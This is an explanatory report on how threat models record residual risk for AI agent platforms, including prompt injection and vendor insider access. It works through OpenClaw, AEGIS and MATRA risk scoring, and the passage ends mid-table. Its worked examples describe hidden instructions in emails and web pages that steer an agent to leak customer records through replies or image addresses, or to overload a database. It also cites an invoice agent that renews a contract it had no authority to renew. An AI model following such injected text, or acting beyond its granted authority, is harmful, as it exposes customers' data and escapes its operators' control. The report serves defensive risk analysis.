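# Residual risks accepted in AI agent platform threat models, including insider access at the vendor

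## What is an AI agent platform, and why is some risk always left over?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records. An AI agent platform is the software and infrastructure that runs agents, holds their settings and connects them to a company's data. Before using one, a careful company writes a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong and what defences are in place. No set of defences removes every risk. What remains is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to spend more on reducing it, monitor it or accept it. One such risk is that a vendor insider, meaning an employee or contractor of the company behind the platform, misuses authorised access to its systems.

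### How an agent works

Suppose a firm uses an agent to handle its customer-service inbox. The agent reads each email, queries the customer database and drafts a reply, which an employee approves before it goes out.

When an email arrives, software called the harness builds a prompt from the firm's standing instructions, the text of the email and a list of the available tools. The model returns text, which may be a request to look up an order. The harness passes the request to a connector, software that links the agent to an outside service such as the database. The database returns the record, the harness adds it to the prompt and calls the model again, and this repeats until there is a draft. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, described the harness in similar terms in a March submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many connectors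 follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic developed and later donated to the Linux Foundation.

The model only produces text and never accesses the database directly. The effects that text can have depend on the harness, the connectors, the credentials they use and the environment the system runs in. That environment has to isolate the agent from other systems, because a harness does not do so by itself.

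Ordinary software could do some of this work with less risk. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. Conventional software would have stopped because no rule covered the case, and an employee would have recognised a new contract and asked someone. The agent's permissions allowed every step, but it had no authority to renew the contract, so part of the risk of using an agent exists even without an attacker.

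### Who runs what

The inbox agent involves up to four parties. The customer is the firm that uses it. The vendor builds or operates the agent platform. The model provider runs the language model, and the cloud host owns the underlying machines. One company may fill several of these roles. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agent products built on their own models.

OpenAI divides deployments by who operates the agent. In an enterprise-managed deployment, the customer runs the agent on infrastructure it controls and uses a model provider only for the model's output. In a platform-managed deployment, a provider operates both the platform and the harness, and takes on much of the responsibility for security.

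| | Enterprise-managed | Platform-managed |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and the environment it runs in | Customer | Vendor |
| Security of the infrastructure | Customer | Mostly the vendor, which must also keep its customers' data apart |
| Credentials for email and database | Customer | Vendor protects those it stores or brokers; customer limits the access it grants |
| Who may use the agent, what it may reach, when a person must approve | Customer | Customer |
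| Running the model and processing what reaches it | Model provider | Model provider, often the vendor itself |

The bottom row is easy to overlook, but a firm that runs everything else on its own servers still sends the text of its customers' emails to the model provider unless it also runs the model. OpenAI's division does not include the cloud host, which sits under both columns whenever the customer or the vendor rents its machines.

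In a mixed arrangement, the vendor might run the harness while the connector to the customer database stays inside the firm's own network. Under OpenAI's rule, the firm is still responsible for that connector, even though a remote agent sends it requests.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model for the inbox agent would first list what is worth protecting: the customer records, the database credential, and the firm's ability to write to people in its own name. It would then list who might attack these and by what route, and set a defence against each route. OpenAI also asks that the threat model connect the agent's authorised task to the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority it can exercise, name an accountable owner for each serious effect, and record the changes that should trigger a fresh review. One such change would be a connector gaining write access when it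 could previously only read.

Much of the analysis happens at trust boundaries, the points in a system where data or control passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. The inbox agent has several. A stranger's email crosses one when it enters the prompt, and a database request crosses another when it leaves the harness. In a platform-managed deployment, everything also crosses a third, from the firm to the vendor. Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's map of AI security risks, places the central difficulty at the first of these boundaries, where the system must distinguish its user's commands from untrusted material that arrives with them.

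### Inherent risk, residual risk and the four treatments

NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) defines inherent risk as the risk an organisation would face if management did nothing about it, a definition borrowed from an accounting-world framework. Hardly any system runs with no precautions at all, so NIST usually refers to "current" risk instead. Residual risk is what remains after the organisation responds. NIST's glossary gives three slightly different definitions of it. Two cover the risk left after security measures or controls only. The third covers the risk left after every response the organisation has documented and performed, which would include buying insurance.

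The size of a risk combines its likelihood with its impact. NIST's word for the combination is exposure, and where both halves have numbers the formula is a multiplication:

exposure = probability of the event × total loss if it happens

In a made-up example, the firm puts the yearly chance that a reply discloses another customer's record at 10%, and the cost of such an incident at $200,000, so the exposure is $20,000 a year. The firm then restricts each database lookup to the record of whoever sent the email, and judges that the chance falls to 1%. The residual exposure of $2,000 a year remains because the restriction might have a bug, or somebody might forge the sender's address.

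There are four usual treatments for a risk:

- **Avoid** it, by giving up the activity that creates it: the firm never connects the agent to payment details.
- **Reduce** it (NIST says "mitigate"), by adding controls that make the event less likely or less harmful, such as the restriction on lookups.
- **Transfer** it, by sharing the consequences with another party such as an insurer, though the loss of customers' trust stays with the firm.
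- **Accept** it, by bearing a risk that falls within the limits the organisation has set for itself.

NIST's entry for acceptance adds that no further action is needed "except for monitoring", so monitoring a risk is separate from accepting it, though the two often go together.

### Prompt injection, the risk that cannot be patched away

Prompt injection is the standard example of a security flaw that, unlike most, has no fix so far, at least for agents. It is text planted in material that the model processes, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the inbox case, an attacker emails the firm an ordinary complaint and adds an instruction in white type for the agent to look up a different customer and include that person's address in the reply. The employee who skims the email sees only the complaint, but the harness puts the whole text into the prompt.

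The firm can't simply filter this out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing the problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and a badly built site runs them. The cure is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never read the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the firm's instructions and the stranger's complaint as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. Developers can mark the untrusted part, train the model to give it less weight and scan for known tricks. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. A filter for suspicious phrases does little, since an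 attacker can keep rewording the same request.

The test results fit that account. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat. When the instructions were inside content that an agent was processing, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The higher rate matters more for the inbox agent, because strangers can reach it only through the content it processes. At that rate, about four in a hundred planted emails would succeed if they were as good as the attacks in the test.

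Anthropic's Opus 5 did better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, and on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But a true success rate of 1% would still often produce zero successes in 129 tries, and an attacker with a mailing list can try far more times than that. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, records successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

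David C is slightly more cautious about the theory, writing that there is "a good chance" no complete fix will ever come, but he firmly advises whoever owns the risk to treat prompt injection as residual and design around it. He passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing text from some party should hold only that party's privileges. In the inbox example, an email from a stranger could then trigger only actions the stranger could have taken alone. The rule is sound, but it makes the agent less useful, because much of the agent's value lies in doing things the customer can't. Where even the reduced risk is too high, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model. Not using one for that task is avoidance, the first of the four treatments.

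### Blast radius

If some attacks will get through, it makes sense to ask how much harm one could do. OpenAI distinguishes an agent's reachable surface, which is everything it can read, do or contact, from its effective blast radius, which is "the harm still possible after security controls are enforced". The blast radius describes impact, so a firm can estimate it without knowing how likely an attack is. This is useful when the likelihood depends on how inventive unknown attackers are.

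OpenAI analyses an agent much like the inbox agent, one that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person's approval before anything is sent limits one kind of harm, but the agent may already have read a sensitive record, and data can still leave in other ways. Google mentions that an agent can leak data through a web address or an embedded image. A draft might contain an image whose address includes a customer's details, and if the employee's screen loads the image automatically, the data leaves before anyone presses send. To reduce the possible harm, the firm would have to limit what the agent can read and where its output can go, as well as what it can send.

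Anthropic, a model maker, takes the same view. It told NIST that no model will resist every hostile input, so it is useful for customers to ask how much damage would follow when one fails. The same successful injection does far less damage when the model is in a tight sandbox with few tools than when it has access to a store of credentials.

### Vendor staff

Vendor staff pose a different kind of leftover risk. Prompt injection comes from outside, and the customer can reduce its effects by limiting what the agent may access. An engineer at the vendor, however, does not go through the agent. In a platform-managed deployment, the vendor operates the harness and may store the credentials for the firm's email and database. Its staff have to patch the servers, trace failures and restore lost data. As vendors commonly run such services, that work requires privileged access, meaning permission to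 read or change live systems beyond what an ordinary user has. The vendor uses the same access that could expose the firm's records to keep the service running. The approval step in the inbox controls what the agent sends but does not limit what an engineer can read.

OpenAI's guide lists eight classes of attack and failure for customers to test, from prompt injection to tampering with audit logs, but none is an attack by the provider's own staff. The list is only illustrative, and a customer could hardly test for that anyway. OpenAI acknowledges that customers may not be able to see parts of the infrastructure, and advises them to find out what evidence the provider can supply. NIST does cover this risk, with an example in which a software provider's employees access and tamper with a client's financial data. It suggests several controls, including an access-log monitor, installed by the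 software provider itself, that alerts the client when the provider's staff open the customer database without needing to.

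## How does a threat model write down a risk it has not removed?

A threat model usually gives each threat its own entry, with a line for the risk that remains after the defences are applied. The usefulness of that line depends on the other fields in the entry. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, publishes its entries in full. Its *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* covers 22 threats and sorts them by stage of attack, from scouting the target to doing the damage. The stages come from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Comparison with an older copy, which OpenClaw (2026) dated 4 February, shows what had changed by November.

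### Two OpenClaw entries

Every entry has a catalogue number and the same six fields. Here are the entries for token theft and direct prompt injection as they stood in February.

| Field | Token theft | Direct prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An attacker steals authentication tokens from configuration files | An attacker sends prompts written to manipulate the agent |
| Attack vector | Malware, unauthorised access to the device, exposed backups | Messages containing hostile instructions |
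| Affected components | Credential and configuration storage | The model and every way of giving it input |
| Current mitigations | File permissions | Detection of known patterns; markers around outside content |
| Residual risk | High: tokens stored in plaintext | Critical: detection without blocking, and sophisticated attacks get past it |
| Recommendations | Encrypt stored tokens and rotate them | Several layers of defence, checks on output, user confirmation of sensitive actions |

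An authentication token is a string that a service accepts in place of a password, so anyone who copies one can use the account. File permissions, which control who can open a file, keep other users of the same computer from reading a stored token. But malware running under the owner's account can still read it, and a backup on another machine may not have the same protection. Encrypting the backup would help, and regularly replacing tokens, known as rotation, would shorten the time a stolen one works.

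The most useful part of the entry is the reason for the rating, because anyone can check it by opening the file to see whether the tokens are still in plaintext. If they aren't, the rating should come down. In November, the tokens were still in plaintext. OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)*, the page with the current entry, has the same mitigation, rating and two recommendations. MITRE (2026) had warned in February, after investigating OpenClaw, that attackers could use an agent's internet access to steal stored credentials and take over the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model*, an outside analysis, rates a very similar flaw (model providers' keys kept in configuration files) as Critical, one level above OpenClaw's own rating.

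The prompt-injection entry in OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* did change. The word "Critical" is gone, and the residual risk is now "Model-tier dependent". The maintainers cite a public contest in 2026 where attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both older than the models in the previous section. The contest scored concealment as well as execution, so the figures may leave out attacks that worked but were easy to spot. The maintainers add that attackers who adapt to the best defences still beat them more than 80% of the time, and that smaller or older models are much easier to steer.

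This is more useful than a single word because an operator can see that the choice of model and the kind of attacker both matter a great deal. But it is no longer a rating, so nobody can rank it against token theft. The summary table on the main page still has the old "Critical" rating.

In the mitigations field, the maintainers list both pattern detection and their policy of treating prompt injection as out of scope for vulnerability reports unless it bypasses another boundary. The policy may reduce the number of reports they have to review, but it isn't a mitigation because it doesn't stop attacks.

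### No owner, decision or expiry date

OpenClaw's entries have no fields for a risk owner (the named person who answers for the risk), a decision to accept the risk, or the date that decision would expire. The review process in OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* has no step for settling any of these. Anyone may report a threat. The maintainers review it within 48 hours, check that it is feasible, assign a risk level and merge it into the document.

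This makes sense because OpenClaw runs on other people's computers, and its maintainers can't accept a risk on behalf of someone they have never met. In places they explicitly leave the decision to the operator. For instructions hidden in web pages and emails, they advise operators to fit tools and sandboxing "to the blast radius you accept". OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* describes running without a sandbox as "a deliberate operator choice". An operator who takes this decision seriously needs to keep their own record of it, because the public threat model can't include it.

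The argument doesn't apply to repairs, though. Building token encryption into OpenClaw is the maintainers' job, and they have listed it as a short-term recommendation since February without a name or date. GitLab's guide for its own engineers, *Threat Modeling HowTo*, calls for a follow-up task for each threat, with a directly responsible individual and a due date.

MAESTRO, a method for agent systems based on a guide from the security community OWASP, devotes one of its ten phases to residual risk. The analyst starts from the severity and likelihood of each threat, subtracts only the reduction that working controls achieve, and classifies the remaining risk as mitigated, accepted, transferred or deferred. A deferred risk is one to be fixed later, so its record needs a timeline and some interim protection. Token theft in OpenClaw looks like a deferred risk with no timeline.

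For an accepted risk, MAESTRO requires these details:

- the current level of the risk and the business reason for bearing it
- any compensating controls, meaning substitutes for a safeguard that is missing or impossible
- the name and role of the owner
- a review schedule, from monthly for critical risks to yearly for low ones
- the events that would reopen the decision

The owner of an accepted risk should come from the business and not only from the technical staff, because the engineer who understands the flaw is seldom the person who has to answer to customers if something goes wrong.

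Practice can fall far short of this. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, written for a set of tools that control what agents may do, lists nine residual risks but gives no rating, owner or decision for any of them. One is that people who approve an agent's actions make unsafe decisions under time pressure, which is a real weakness of any approval step, including the one in the inbox example.

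### Ratings that contradict each other

OpenClaw's main page also has a risk matrix, a table that combines likelihood and impact into a level and a priority. P0 means immediate work, P1 short-term and P2 medium-term. Four of its 13 rows don't fit together. (A skill, in the first of them, is a downloadable extension from OpenClaw's marketplace.)

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Level | Priority |
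|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious skill harvests credentials | Medium | Critical | **Critical** | P0 |
| An attacker executes commands on the user's system | Medium | Critical | **High** | P1 |
| An attacker exhausts computing resources or credits | High | Medium | **High** | P1 |
| A skill evades the marketplace's moderation | High | Medium | **Medium** | P2 |

Credential harvesting and command execution have the same likelihood and impact but different levels. The same is true of resource exhaustion and evasion of moderation. Each of the four rows was the same in November as in February.

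The project's rule for contributors doesn't resolve the problem with the matrix. It rates medium likelihood with critical impact as High, and reserves Critical for high likelihood with critical impact, or "full system compromise". Perhaps the maintainers regarded credential harvesting as a full compromise. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* justifies the rating by noting that skills run with the agent's privileges. But an attacker who can execute any command on a machine has compromised it at least as fully, so the exception should cover both threats or neither. The rule doesn't explicitly cover high likelihood with medium impact.

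Another possibility is that the matrix shows inherent risk and the entries show the risk that remains after controls. Malicious skills fit that reading, since they are rated Critical in the matrix and High in OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*. Command execution and poisoned updates to existing skills don't fit, because their ratings are higher in the entries than in the matrix, and adding controls shouldn't increase a risk. Command execution rises from High to Critical, and poisoned updates rise from Medium to High.

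Some of the mismatch looks like neglect. In February, the marketplace's filters checked a skill's name, description and file paths but never its code. By November, they also scanned the code, and a language model reviewed each new skill. The maintainers had lowered the entry for malicious skills from Critical to High, but nobody had changed the matrix row. In another case, the rating does not reflect progress. OpenClaw now deobfuscates commands before checking them against its list of approved ones. It did not do this in February, yet the residual risk of a bypass is still rated High.

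The levels matter because they determine the priorities. Skill sandboxing, which addresses credential harvesting, counts as immediate work, while better command approvals can wait. The other nine threats have no row and so no priority. They include tool argument injection, in which an attacker manipulates the values an agent passes to a tool. Its residual risk is High because the defence "relies on user judgment". Numerical scoring has its own problems, but any scale should produce the same rating from the same inputs.

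### An entry for an administrator

AEGIS, a small project, develops software that checks an agent's actions against a policy before they reach other systems. It is useful here only as an example of how to write down residual risks. AEGIS (2026) lists seven on one page, including the risk that a system administrator with access to policies or keys deliberately does something unauthorised.

This administrator is whoever runs the AEGIS software, and could work for either the vendor or the customer. AEGIS lists this attacker only as an insider with elevated access.

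AEGIS gives the level as Critical above the list of controls, and it isn't clear whether the level takes them into account. The controls are signatures that reveal tampering with a policy, a log of everything administrators do, alerts when a policy changes, and approval by two people for sensitive changes. This resembles an OpenClaw entry, but AEGIS also describes what the controls can't stop. Both administrators might collude and hide what they did. Someone with physical access to the audit storage could remove the evidence, and someone with root access, which is full control of the machine, could delete the log.

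AEGIS then sets conditions for accepting the risk. The organisation needs a programme against insider threats, audit storage that nobody can alter, and regular surprise audits. It should not accept the risk without compensating controls, and AEGIS suggests copies of the log in different places, unannounced tests, cross-checks against other records such as change tickets, and background checks on staff. The conditions are the best part of the entry because a reader can check which of them hold.

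AEGIS lists deletion of the log by someone with root access as an "unmitigable" scenario, yet it also recommends write-once storage, which is meant to prevent such deletion. "Unmitigable" seems to mean only that the AEGIS software can't prevent the scenario alone. The project's summary of the risk supports this reading, since it leaves the remaining risk to organisational controls outside the product.

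AEGIS gives three reasons why the risk cannot be eliminated. The first, that the insider "has legitimate access by design", is sound, because an administrator who couldn't change a policy couldn't do the job, and the software cannot detect from a command whether the person typing it is honest. This shows that somebody must have access, but not how many people need it, for how long, or to how much. AEGIS also says, correctly, that nobody can audit every physical and logical action, but an auditor mainly needs the actions that involve policies, keys or data.

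The remaining reason AEGIS gives is that detecting collusion is "NP-hard", but this explains nothing. NP-hard is a computer science term for problems that no known method can solve quickly in every case. It applies only when a problem's inputs and valid answers are precisely defined, and AEGIS defines neither. Even with those definitions and a proof, the result would only describe how computing time grows as cases get larger, and this case involves two administrators. Delivery companies routinely solve NP-hard routing problems well enough for their purposes. Collusion is hard to detect because two people who agree to it over lunch leave no evidence for a computer to analyse.

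The entry also doesn't record that anyone has accepted the risk. It lists conditions for accepting it, and a separate table sets out whose approval each level needs, but the entry gives no name or date. The page still ends by describing its residual risks as "documented, accepted, and actively managed".

### Accepting a risk without saying so

A team can also accept a risk without writing an entry for it, by ruling it out of scope, assuming it will not occur, or closing the reports that mention it.

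A threat model can record a risk it has not removed by declaring it out of scope. Lending Agent's *Threat model*, for a chat agent that takes retail customers through a credit application, explicitly excludes network attacks, denial of service and account takeover on the grounds that the hosting platform and the credit broker's login system handle them. This is close to transferring the risk, and a reviewer can ask the host whether it agrees. If an exclusion names no responsible party, the reviewer has no one to ask, and whoever deploys the software bears the risk, perhaps without knowing it. OpenClaw's threat model stated in February that nothing was explicitly out of scope. The November version refers readers to a separate security policy for the reports it excludes, including those about prompt injection on its own and exposure of the software to the public internet.

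*Assumption.* The Lending Agent document also states, "We assume the provider is honest." The provider is Anthropic, whose model the agent uses. The document does consider a breach at the provider and has a good defence against it. The application treats everything the model returns as untrusted, and ordinary code decides who is eligible and at what price, so a corrupted model can't approve a loan. The document concludes that the residual risk is an outage. But this defence covers only the model's replies. The application also sends the provider customers' personal details, which a dishonest employee with access could read without altering any reply. The document should list this risk, but it relies on the assumption of honesty instead.

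Apache Magpie (2026), a set of agent skills for open-source maintainers, also puts this risk out of scope. It trusts the model provider's infrastructure and data handling, and leaves them to the provider's own threat model. Magpie's maintainers are more careful with assumptions, however. They label each claim by its source: written documentation, a maintainer's confirmation on the record, an assumption, or an inference from the code. Under their current policy, they can't close a security report based on an assumption or inference alone.

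OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists "common findings closed as no-action". The list includes prompt injection, unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. It also includes the default setting that lets an agent outside a sandbox read other users' conversations on the same gateway (the program that receives messages and passes them to the agents). OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

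A busy project needs such a list so that its maintainers don't argue the same points with every new reporter. But closing a report only settles whether the behaviour is a bug, not whether the person running the software can accept it, and that person may never read the list. For a single trusted operator, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which the maintainers call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Yet the entries for command execution and tool argument injection both list approvals as a current mitigation. Someone who read only those entries would assume approvals are on, when they may be off.

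### The missing row

The OpenClaw, AEGIS, Lending Agent and Microsoft threat models have no row for the vendor's own staff. The closest match is the AEGIS administrator. OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator, so it does not count misuse by that person as a threat. Lending Agent lists six adversaries, including a retailer's dishonest employee and a breach at the model provider, but not the people who run the application server.

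Two other projects have rows for related risks. AegisAgent's *Threat Model (June 2026 reset)* (2026), which comes from a different project despite the name, covers an agent's owner approving their own high-risk action. It rates the residual risk Medium because two-person approval is optional, which is as easy to check as OpenClaw's plaintext tokens. Apache Magpie lists the risk of a change to its main code that no second person has reviewed. Either a dishonest maintainer or an outsider with a stolen account could make such a change.

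This sample is small and skewed. Users run OpenClaw, Magpie and Microsoft's toolkit themselves, so the developers need no standing access to anyone's data. Omitting insiders matters more for Lending Agent, where somebody operates a server that handles applicants' personal details. Anyone following MAESTRO would at least be prompted to consider insiders, since its list of attackers includes employees, contractors and partners with legitimate access.

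### A complete entry

The firm with the inbox agent would therefore have to write the row itself. Suppose the vendor runs the platform and stores the firm's credentials, and the firm cannot inspect the vendor's controls. Under MAESTRO, the firm should count a control as planned, not implemented, unless the vendor's attestations or an outside audit provide evidence for it. The entry below is made up, and its ratings are judgements expressed in words.

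| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A person with authorised access at the vendor reads, copies or misuses what the firm entrusts to the agent |
| Assets | Customer records, the text of emails, the stored email and database credentials |
| Route | An engineer opens the live system to trace a fault and reads the prompts, or copies the database credential and queries the database directly |
| Controls the firm has tested | The database credential can read records but not change them, and the database refuses more than 300 lookups a day. The email credential can save drafts but not send them |
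| Controls the firm cannot test | According to the vendor, staff need a colleague's approval to open live data, and the platform logs each access. The firm has seen no evidence, so it counts both as planned |
| Risk before controls | High |
| Residual risk | Medium: the daily limit slows bulk copying, but an engineer could still read every email that the agent processes |
| What the controls cannot stop | Misuse in the course of genuine repair work; two colleagues who approve each other's access |
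| Decision | Accept until 30 June 2027 |
| Justification | The firm has nobody who could run the platform, and answering by hand would double its reply times |
| Compensating control | The firm removes payment details from emails before they reach the vendor |
| Conditions | The vendor supplies an independent audit report by 31 March 2027, and the daily limit stays in force |
| Signals and response | If a database lookup matches no incoming email, the firm revokes the credential that day and asks the vendor for its access log |
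| Risk owner | Ana Reyes, head of customer service |
| Accepted by | Tom Baker, managing director, 1 December 2026 |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, then every three months |
| Events that bring the review forward | The agent gains write access; the vendor reports an incident or brings in a new support contractor |

The entry has both a review date and an expiry date because missing them has different consequences. If everyone forgets the March review, the acceptance stays in force and the firm goes on bearing the risk. The acceptance lapses if everyone forgets the expiry at the end of June, and the firm is then running the agent without anyone's permission until somebody decides again.

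One control from the earlier example, the restriction of each database lookup to the sender's own record, is deliberately absent because it does not reduce this risk. In this deployment the restriction runs in the harness, and an engineer who holds the database credential can query the database without going through the harness.

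## How is the size of the remaining risk estimated?

Firms seldom have enough past incidents to calculate how often someone will misuse their agents, so most estimates of residual risk are structured guesses. An analyst rates a few simpler factors, such as how much skill an attack takes, and fixed tables turn those ratings into a level of risk. The ratings still depend on judgement, but readers can see each one. The same ratings also always give the same level of risk, which was not true of OpenClaw's risk matrix.

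*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for AI agents and applies it to OpenClaw. The method adapts NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). NIST's approach scores how likely an attacker is to try something and how likely the attempt is to do harm, combines the two into an overall likelihood, and then combines that with the impact. NIST warns that this likelihood is a score based on evidence and expert judgement, not a statistical probability.

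### From assets to attack trees

In the case study, a hypothetical developer runs an online booking platform alone. OpenClaw runs on the developer's workstation, takes instructions through the messaging app Telegram and answers customers' support emails. It can run shell commands and query the live database of customers, bookings and invoices. It runs without a sandbox, which is the default.

The analyst first maps how data moves through the system and lists the assets. The seven assets here include the database, the stored credentials and the platform's end users. End users count because an attacker could use the agent to send them messages they would trust.

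The analyst then chooses the threat sources, keeping only those with a credible motive and a way in. For each asset, the system's owner rates the business impact of losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A High rating means major disruption or heavy losses, with slow or perhaps impossible recovery. These ratings are used to produce impact scenarios, each naming an asset and a concrete harm, such as customer records leaving the database. Eight of the nine scenarios in the case study have a High impact, so their ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood.

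Each scenario becomes the root of an attack tree. The next level lists the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve. Each objective branches into techniques, and each technique into vectors, which are the concrete ways of using it in this system. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique, and a hidden instruction in a support email is one of its vectors. The attacker needs only one working vector for each objective.

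### The lookup tables

Every vector gets two ratings. Capability fit compares what the attacker can do with the skill that the vector demands:

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs low skill | Vector needs moderate skill | Vector needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works against the existing controls. It is High if no control applies. A second table combines it with capability fit to give the likelihood of the vector:

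| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

Two rules then carry the result up the tree:

likelihood of an objective = the highest likelihood among its vectors

likelihood of a scenario = the lowest likelihood among its required objectives

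The first rule uses the highest value because an attacker will take the easiest route to each objective. But every objective has to succeed, so the scenario is only as likely as the hardest one.

The last table combines the scenario's likelihood with its impact:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
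| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

The numbers only put risks in order. A 6 is worse than a 3, but it does not mean twice the expected loss.

### A customer steals other customers' records

The worked example closely resembles the inbox agent. A malicious customer with little technical skill wants other customers' records. The attack aims to manipulate the agent and get the data out. The customer sends a support email whose attachment contains hidden instructions, for example in invisible characters. The agent reads the instructions, queries the database and sends out the results, all in one turn.

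With the default settings, both objectives are High. The impact is also High because disclosing personal data has regulatory consequences, so the risk is 9.

If the developer turns on a sandbox that runs shell commands in a container with no network access, the agent can no longer send the records to the attacker's server with curl, a command-line program for transferring data. But OpenClaw's message tool runs outside the container, so the agent can still email the records. It can also leak them through the address of an image in its Telegram reply, as the inbox agent could in a draft. The objective is rated by its easiest route, so its rating stays High and the risk is still 9.

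The developer then adds an allow-list, which restricts whom the agent may email, and output sanitisation, which strips or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data. Van hamme and colleagues rate every route for leaking data as Low once both controls are in place.

| Configuration | Manipulating the agent | Getting the data out | Scenario likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
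| Sandbox without network access | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitisation | High | Low | Low | 3 |

The manipulation objective never improves, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails. All of the reduction comes from a smaller blast radius.

The Low rating for email looks optimistic, however, because the attacker is a customer and a support agent has to be able to reply to customers. If the allow-list includes the attacker's address, the agent can put the stolen records in an ordinary reply. The developer would also need a control like the inbox agent's, which restricts each lookup to the sender's own record.

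### Accidents and overload in the same database

MATRA also covers harm without an attacker. In one scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them.

For accidents, the inherent likelihood of error replaces capability fit. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of the faulty command as Moderate and the likelihood that it executes as High, since the agent can write to the database freely. The scenario's overall likelihood is therefore Moderate, and with a High impact the risk is 6. Giving the agent a read-only database role lowers the likelihood of execution to Low and the risk to 3.

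The owner rated the impact of accidental corruption of the database Moderate and of deliberate corruption High. The method gives each scenario the highest rating across all threat sources, so the accident is also rated High. With a Moderate rating, its risk would fall from 4 to 2.

In another scenario, a competitor hides an instruction in a web page that the agent reads. The agent then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking, which overloads the database and takes the platform offline. A read-only role would not prevent this, because the query only reads data. Limits on the time and resources a query can use lower this risk from 9 to 3. The network sandbox doesn't help in either scenario, because the agent needs the database to do its work.

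These results do not all follow from the published tables. For the accident, the combination table would turn a Moderate inherent likelihood with no controls into High, but the published rating stays at Moderate, on the reasoning that the inherent likelihood sets an upper limit. The same table would rate execution under the read-only role as Moderate, which would leave the risk at 6. Both published ratings fit a simpler rule of taking the lower of the two inputs. The competitor's drop to 3 fits the tables only if overloading the database takes high skill, but one line of code can do it.

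### A vendor insider in the same tables

The method's list of threat sources, adapted from NIST's, includes a privileged insider, but the case study selects only a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. The omission is understandable because the developer works alone and has no staff. However, the agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's model and its messages through Telegram, so employees of those companies are still possible insider threats.

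The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the tables for attackers to the inbox agent when the vendor runs the platform and stores the firm's database credential. The threat source is an engineer at the vendor with privileged access, and the impact is High, as in the customer-data case. The engineer does not need to manipulate the agent. The engineer's two objectives are to open the records and to take them out of the vendor's systems.

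Opening records with a working credential takes little skill, and neither does photographing a screen. When a vector needs only low skill, capability fit is High for every attacker, so the engineer's ability makes no difference. The result then depends on how well the vendor defends the harder of the two objectives:

| Residual success likelihood | Likelihood of the scenario | Risk |
|---|---|---|
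| High: no effective control | High | 9 |
| Moderate: controls stop some attempts | High | 9 |
| Low: controls stop most attempts | Moderate | 6 |

A High-impact scenario cannot score below 6 while the engineer still has a route to both objectives, however good the vendor's controls are. An approval system that stops half of all attempts doesn't change the score. The malicious customer scenario could score 3 because the tables allow a lower capability fit when a weak attacker faces a route that demands some skill, but an insider with a working credential doesn't need that skill.

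The firm's hypothetical entry in the previous section listed this residual risk as Medium. The risk would score higher under MATRA. Because the firm has no evidence that the vendor's controls work, the score is 9 if the impact is High. To reach Moderate, with a score of 4, the firm would need proof that those controls stop most attempts and that its own compensating control reduces the impact to Moderate. The firm can work on reducing the impact without waiting for the vendor.

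### How much of the insider's score comes from the table

The minimum of 6 is partly a product of MATRA's three-step scale. Here is the same insider under several rules, assuming that an attempt is likely and that the vendor's controls are strong:

| Rule | Overall likelihood | Risk at High impact |
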